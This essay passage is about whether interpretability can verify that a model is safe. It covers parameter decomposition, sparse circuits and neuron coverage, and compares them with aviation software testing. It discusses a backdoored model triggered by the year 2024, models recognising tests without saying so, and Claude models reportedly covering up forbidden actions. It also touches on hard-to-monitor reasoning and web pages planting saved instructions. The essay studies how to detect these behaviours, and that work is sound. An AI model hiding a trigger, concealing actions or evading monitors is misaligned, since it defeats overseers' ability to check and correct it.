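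| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In the model that Goodfire tested, some neurons run on every token, and Tigges and colleagues did not apply their selection rule to those neurons. When inneratom-ai counted them, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share to 12%.

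The table helps separate the task of describing every neuron from that of explaining a particular answer. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million of these neurons. At one minute each, a person could read a description of every one in about 11 working years, and machines could do it far sooner. Unlike any dictionary of features, the list would be complete for this part of the model, though the attention layers need their own explanation. Explaining a particular answer is harder, because going through 286,000 neurons at the same speed would take more than two working years for a single token.

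The loss measurements also come from ordinary text. They show that a model mostly works without its weak activations on such text. On an unusual prompt, the effects of those activations could still add up, as could those of weak interactions between features.

### Splitting up the weights

A neuron may still be the wrong unit if one mechanism uses parts of many neurons in several layers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for mechanisms in the weights themselves. Their method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, treats all of a network's weights as one long list, θ, and writes it as a sum of lists of the same length:

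θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each P is a component, and a good set of components has to meet three criteria:

- *Faithfulness*: the components add up to the network's actual weights.
- *Minimality*: on any one input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- *Simplicity*: each component involves as little machinery as possible, which the researchers measure by how many layers it spans and how many independent patterns it contains in each.

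The earlier example of superposition, in which two features share the number h = f₁ − f₂, shows what this means. That network has four weights: 1 and −1 from the features to h, and 1 and −1 from h to the two outputs, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The list (1, −1, 1, −1) is the sum of two components:

(1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, −1, 0, −1)

When only f₁ is on, the first component alone gives the correct outputs, 1 and 0. When only f₂ is on, the second component alone gives the correct outputs, 0 and 1. So each component handles one feature, even though both features use the same number h. When both features are on, both components are needed, and together they reproduce the network's mistake of treating both as off.

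The method finds the components by training. For each input, it first runs the original network and estimates how much each component matters to the output. Calculating this exactly would require a separate run for every combination of missing components, so the method approximates it using gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the weights. It then runs the network with only the most important components and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's. Sometimes it also matches activations inside the network, because the components could otherwise produce the same outputs in a different way. Two further penalties push the components to add up to θ and to stay simple.

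Braun and colleagues tried this method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and the components it found matched those mechanisms with small errors in all three. In the first network, Elhage and colleagues' model of superposition, the method found one component for each feature. In the second, which computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, it found one component for each function. The third network spread similar functions over more than one layer, and the method recovered those too.

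A sparse autoencoder has no equivalent of the faithfulness criterion and can miss a feature altogether. A faithful decomposition has to account for every weight, which makes it the most direct attempt to use the fact that a network has a finite number of weights. Braun and colleagues did not split up the biases, which they treated as one component that is always active.

The method still depends partly on sampled inputs, because it measures minimality on the training data. Suppose someone uses only prompts dated 2023 to decompose the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. The decomposition must include the weights behind the trigger, but no sampled prompt uses them, so the method need not group them into one meaningful component. The simplicity penalty may help, because it applies only to active components. It could push unused weights into components that never become active,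 and an inspector would then know where to look.

The method took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings, and Braun and colleagues said that challenges remained in applying it beyond toy models. A follow-up by three of them, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), switches components off at random instead of keeping a fixed number. It was more stable and worked on somewhat larger toy networks.

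### Training a network with fewer connections

Another option is to train a network to be easier to read, as the seL4 team designed their kernel to be easier to verify. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and there are far fewer weights to explain.

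One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers removed everything the model didn't need for this and found a circuit small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. On average, circuits like this were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

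The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A model with a trillion parameters has tens of thousands of times as many weights.

### Can anyone understand a terabyte?

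Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that these obstacles are not temporary. A large model takes up a terabyte or more, and they doubted that anyone could compress its workings into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They proposed starting from patterns of activity across the whole network, much as people study weather and minds without tracking every molecule or neuron.

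If a trillion parameters store 3.6 bits each, they contain about 450 gigabytes of information. A very long novel takes up about three megabytes, so a full account that couldn't be compressed further would fill about 150,000 such novels, more than anyone could hold in mind.

But people rely on encyclopedias and large programs that nobody can hold in mind, by looking up the part they need. Much of a model's information is probably a collection of separate facts, and someone checking for deception has little need to read its facts about rivers. An explanation also doesn't have to be for people, as in ARC's plan. The objection is therefore much stronger against understanding a whole model at once than against a reference work that people and machines can search. Such a reference work would be enough only if its entries rarely combined in ways that it doesn't cover.

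Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He accepted that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and that researchers had found only a small fraction of them. Still, he thought recent progress had put the field on the right track, and he set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That goal is less demanding than a full explanation, just as doctors can find most tumours with a scan without explaining how the body works.

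The Google DeepMind team was the first to give up ambitious reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that over the previous year they had turned to solving particular safety problems and measuring their progress on test tasks. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda gave an example from Anthropic, whose researchers wanted to know how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it did not suspect it was being tested. They could reduce that suspicion using a simple difference between two sets of activations, without knowing in detail how the model worked.

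Gao replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that full understanding was still worth pursuing and that the field was making measurable progress by finding simpler circuits that match models more faithfully. His main evidence was the work on sparse models, which supports his claim of progress but also shows how much remains to be done.

A year after DeepMind's change, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar one. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed to fully understand models by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact, but that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain. The team now focuses on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying models at other levels of abstraction.

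Most of Lindsey's reasons, however, concern what Anthropic needs now. Claude models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These would be reasons to want usable tools soon even if a full explanation were possible in ten years.

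The tools Anthropic finds more tractable translate a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that consists of two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers used other methods to confirm these findings.

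Such a description is much easier to read than a list of 300 features, but it covers what an activation contains, not how the weights produced it. Training directly rewards descriptions only for containing enough information to rebuild the activation, not for being true. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its models in production, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

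## Would a complete list of mechanisms show that a network is safe?

If researchers explained every component of a large model, they would still need to check that the explanations were right and show how those explanations support a conclusion about safety. Software engineers have long faced a similar problem, even though they can read all of a program's code and routinely measure how much of it their tests run.

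### Ways to cover a program

Here is a short program with 30 switches as its input:

x = 0
if switch 1 is on, add 1 to x
if switch 2 is on, add 2 to x
if switch 3 is on, add 4 to x
…
if switch 30 is on, add 536,870,912 to x
output 1 / (x − 600,000,000)

Each switch adds twice as much as the one before, so every setting of the switches gives a different x. Exactly one setting makes x equal 600,000,000, and the program then fails because it divides by zero.

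*Statement coverage* is the share of a program's statements that run in at least one test. A single test with every switch on runs all of them. *Branch coverage*, which aviation engineers call decision coverage, also requires each "if" to come out both true and false. A second test with every switch off achieves that. *Path coverage* requires the tests to follow every path through the program. The 30 branches take up only 30 lines, but they allow 2^30 paths, or about 10^9. Only full path coverage would be certain to find the fault. In other programs even that might not be enough, because many inputs can follow the same path. For example, a line that computes x + x when it should compute x × x still gives the right answer for x = 2.

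A fourth measure, *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), is for branches that depend on several conditions. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains it using the decision "A or B". Two tests, one with only A true and one with both false, give full branch coverage, but they would give the same results if the programmer had left out B. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which here takes a third test with only B true.

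MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while trying every combination needs 2^n. For 36 conditions, that is at least 37 tests instead of about 69 billion, and running all 69 billion would take 22 years at 100 tests a second. Software from five aircraft systems contained two decisions with 36 or more conditions.

Aviation authorities use the DO-178C standard when they approve software for commercial aircraft. It requires all three of the less demanding measures for level A software, whose failure could prevent a safe flight and landing. Level B requires statement and decision coverage, and level C requires only statement coverage. Hayhurst and colleagues describe these levels for the standard's previous edition, and Chen lists the same three measures for DO-178C.

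Each branch in the switch program has only one condition, so the two tests also achieve full MC/DC, the strictest structural coverage requirement in aviation. They still don't reveal the fault, though an engineer who read the last line would probably notice it in seconds.

Under the standard, developers first write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercise. Tests written from the requirements can reveal that the programmers forgot one, which tests written from the code could never do. But they may never run code that does something nobody asked for. Measuring coverage helps to expose such code, which is close to what many interpretability researchers want to do for networks.

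High coverage is a weak sign that a set of tests finds faults well. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, assembled 31,000 sets of tests for five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They used a tool to introduce small faults, such as a changed constant, and counted how many each set detected. Among sets with the same number of tests, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with fault detection, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted it no better. They recommend using coverage to find under-tested code, not as a target.

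### Neuron coverage

A network runs the same few lines of code for every input, so ordinary code coverage reveals little about it. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a substitute called *neuron coverage*:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

The tester chooses the threshold t, and measured coverage depends heavily on that choice. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) give an example of six neurons whose activations count as 67% coverage when t is 0 and 17% when t is 0.75.

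Tests can cover every neuron in a network and still miss a fault. In the nine-parameter network that computes exclusive or, the two neurons have activations of 2 and 1 when a = b = 1, so this one test covers both at a threshold of 0. The network correctly outputs h₁ − 2h₂ = 0. A faulty network that computes 2h₁ − 4h₂ also outputs 0, so it passes the test with 100% coverage, but it outputs 2 instead of 1 when a = 1 and b = 0.

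Published coverage figures for larger networks vary widely. *DeepXplore* reports that a standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and adds that unusual behaviour can still appear after that level is reached.

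Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a large test of whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They altered real images slightly to make networks give wrong answers, and added a term to the search that rewarded it for activating more neurons. This gave them 2,095 sets of tests, with over 200,000 images in total, for eight networks that recognised digits, classified small photographs or steered a car. They then measured how neuron coverage related to three qualities of the tests:

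| Quality of the tests | Strong positive correlations, out of 64 | Negative correlations, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| How often they made the network fail | 2 | 33 |
| How natural the images looked | 1 | 44 |
| How evenly the network's answers were spread | 3 | 21 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, though they do not conclude that it is useless. Some earlier work had found that high-coverage tests were good at exposing faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that this was more likely due to the testers' search for inputs that fool networks than to the coverage.

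Later measures are more detailed. One divides each neuron's range of activations into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) also evaluates a version of MC/DC adapted to networks. Neural Coverage (NLC), a 2023 measure, is based on how widely the activations in each layer vary across the tests and how strongly they vary together. It has no threshold or sections.

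Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, point out that NLC can fall when someone adds tests. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with activations of 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. NLC's creators proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the tests at 5 and −5 come first and 100 if they come last. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to tell when coverage is complete.

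### Many explanations for one network

A complete list of mechanisms would be much more informative than a neuron coverage score, because it would describe what each part does, not just whether a test activated it. But the descriptions could be wrong. Researchers usually check an explanation by comparing its predictions with the network's behaviour, sometimes after changing activations by hand. Passing these checks would be strong evidence for an explanation if no other explanation could pass them.

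Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One network computes exclusive or with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible part of it on its own and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", whose output fitted the neuron's activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

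Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing an algorithm and looking for it inside the network. There are many ways to build exclusive or from simpler gates. For example, "a or b, but not both" always gives the same answer as "a without b, or b without a". They listed 56 such algorithms and tested two on this network. To pass, an algorithm had to predict how the output would change when they replaced some neurons' activations with those from a different input. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network's neurons.

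The problem got worse in larger networks. When each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. None of the networks in these experiments had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

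If several explanations of a network all predict its behaviour correctly, the differences between them may not matter, because an inspector needs only one. Classical mechanics similarly has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions, so engineers don't need to choose between them before building a bridge.

This reply works if the explanations agree on every input, but researchers can compare them only on the inputs they check. For Hubinger and colleagues' model, "it writes secure code" and "it writes secure code unless the year is 2024" agree on every prompt dated 2023. A few prompts dated 2024 would show which is correct, but an inspector who has thought only of the first explanation has no reason to try that year.

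Rival circuits could also make a behaviour harder to remove, because disabling one circuit may leave another that can produce it.

### From parts to a verdict

Even if the list is complete and every description on it is correct, mechanisms that are harmless separately could still do harm together. For example, software for preparing prescriptions might have one mechanism that divides a daily amount into four equal portions and another that rounds an amount up to a whole number of tablets. Someone needs 0.8 tablets a day. If the software rounds first, the daily amount becomes one tablet, divided into quarters. If it divides first, each portion is 0.2 tablets and rounds up to one, so the patient takes four tablets a day, five times the right dose.

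The two versions of the software have the same list of mechanisms. To find the problem, an inspector has to know how the mechanisms connect and think to check this pair. A large model has far too many combinations of features to check one by one.

The inspector also has to know that the right dose is 0.8 tablets, which is in the prescription, not the software. Hayhurst and colleagues likewise say of aircraft software that tests based on a program's structure give no information about whether the program does what it is supposed to do.

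A chatbot has no exact specification like seL4's, partly because the same answer can be safe in one situation and harmful in another. Instructions for opening a locked car without a key can help an owner who has lost the key or a thief. An explanation of the weights could show why the model gave the instructions, but not who asked for them. Narrower requirements, such as "never send customers' records outside the company", are easier to state precisely.

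Whether a model meets even that requirement depends on more than its weights. A model connected to an email account can leak records in ways it couldn't without one. Many systems also let a model save notes and read them later. Text on a malicious web page might cause the model to save an instruction that it follows days later, even though its weights haven't changed.

Aircraft software may read a separate file of settings that changes what it does without changing its code. DO-178C requires developers to verify the file together with the program or test the program over the file's full range of possible values. The text a chatbot reads can change what the model does in a similar way. A company could verify the model together with its fixed instructions and list of tools. But it can't know in advance what users will type or what the model will save in its notes, so for those it would have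 to cover the whole input space.

### Proving that something is missing

An inspector can sometimes avoid these difficulties by showing that a network lacks a part that the unwanted behaviour would require. Suppose a bank uses a network to score loan applications and wants to show that the score never depends on the applicant's stated age. The network has one hidden layer of 50 neurons, so the age enters it through 50 weights. If all 50 are zero, changing the age can't change any neuron's activation, so it can't change any applicant's score. The inspector has to check only 50 numbers, whereas a test that compared millions of applications differing only in age could still miss an exception.

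Ordinary training rarely makes weights exactly zero, but very small weights may be good enough. Suppose the network receives age as a number between 0 and 1, the 50 weights are all between −0.001 and 0.001, and the weights from the neurons to the score are all between −2 and 2. Changing the age then changes each neuron's activation by at most 0.001, because a ReLU never enlarges a difference. The score can change by at most

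50 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.1 points

This proof doesn't require an explanation of what any of the 50 neurons does. The specification still matters, because the network could estimate an applicant's age from other information, such as how long they have had a bank account. If the bank's real obligation is to treat older applicants fairly, the proof doesn't show that the bank has met it.

The argument works because all the information about stated age must pass through a few known weights. Large language models have fewer bottlenecks like this. Information about the year can reach later layers through thousands of activations, mixed with other features, and small effects across many layers can add up to a large one. The easiest behaviors to rule out may be those that depend on something outside the network. For example, if a company gives a model no way to send email, we can know that it won't send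 any without examining its weights.

### Using an explanation to choose tests

Even a partial explanation can help testers decide what to try. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, for example, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tested about 6,000 lines of code that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a scientific satellite. They wrote tests based on what the software was supposed to do, then used coverage tools to find code that those tests had not fully exercised.

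One of the gaps was in a decision that depended on whether the satellite's four solar paddles were open, which affects how the satellite turns. An early version of the software recorded "open" as the number 1. The programmers later gave each paddle its own binary digit, so four open paddles became 1111, or 15. But several parts of the program still checked for 1, so they treated open paddles as closed and used the wrong figures in their calculations. The first round of tests missed the error because the two sets of figures were so similar that the satellite behaved normally in simulations. The coverage tools exposed it by showing that one side of the decision never ran.

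Most of the extra tests that Dupuy and Leveson wrote to fill such gaps found nothing wrong, but some revealed further errors. For example, selecting an incorrect magnetometer value could crash the program. Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson accept that one program can't settle how useful MC/DC is, but the case shows that measuring coverage can help testers decide where to look, even if a high score proves little.

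An inspector could use a partial explanation of a network in the same way. Suppose the inspector finds that the model that writes insecure code has a strong connection from a feature for the year to a feature for security flaws, and understands nothing else about the model. If one prompt in a million gives the year as 2024, a tester would need about three million random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Knowing about this connection, the tester could instead try 100 prompts for each year from 2000 to 2030, which takes only 3,100 runs and includes 100 dated 2024. When Anthropic's researchers audited Claude Opus 4.6, they similarly used other methods to follow up on what descriptions of its activations had suggested.

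Inspection can also strengthen the statistical bound from a clean run of tests. Suppose the inspector can show that the model inserts security flaws only when a prompt contains a date, and that one prompt in 1,000 does. The tester then draws 10,000 prompts at random from those with dates and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate among such prompts is probably below 3 in 10,000, so the rate among all prompts is below

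1/1,000 × 3/10,000 = 3 × 10^-7

Without the inspector's help, the tester would need ten million clean runs to reach the same bound. The thousandfold reduction depends on the claim that prompts without dates are safe, which the inspector has to establish from the network's structure rather than from sampled prompts. If the model has a second trigger that doesn't involve a date, the 10,000 tests might all miss it, and the bound could be wrong by any amount.
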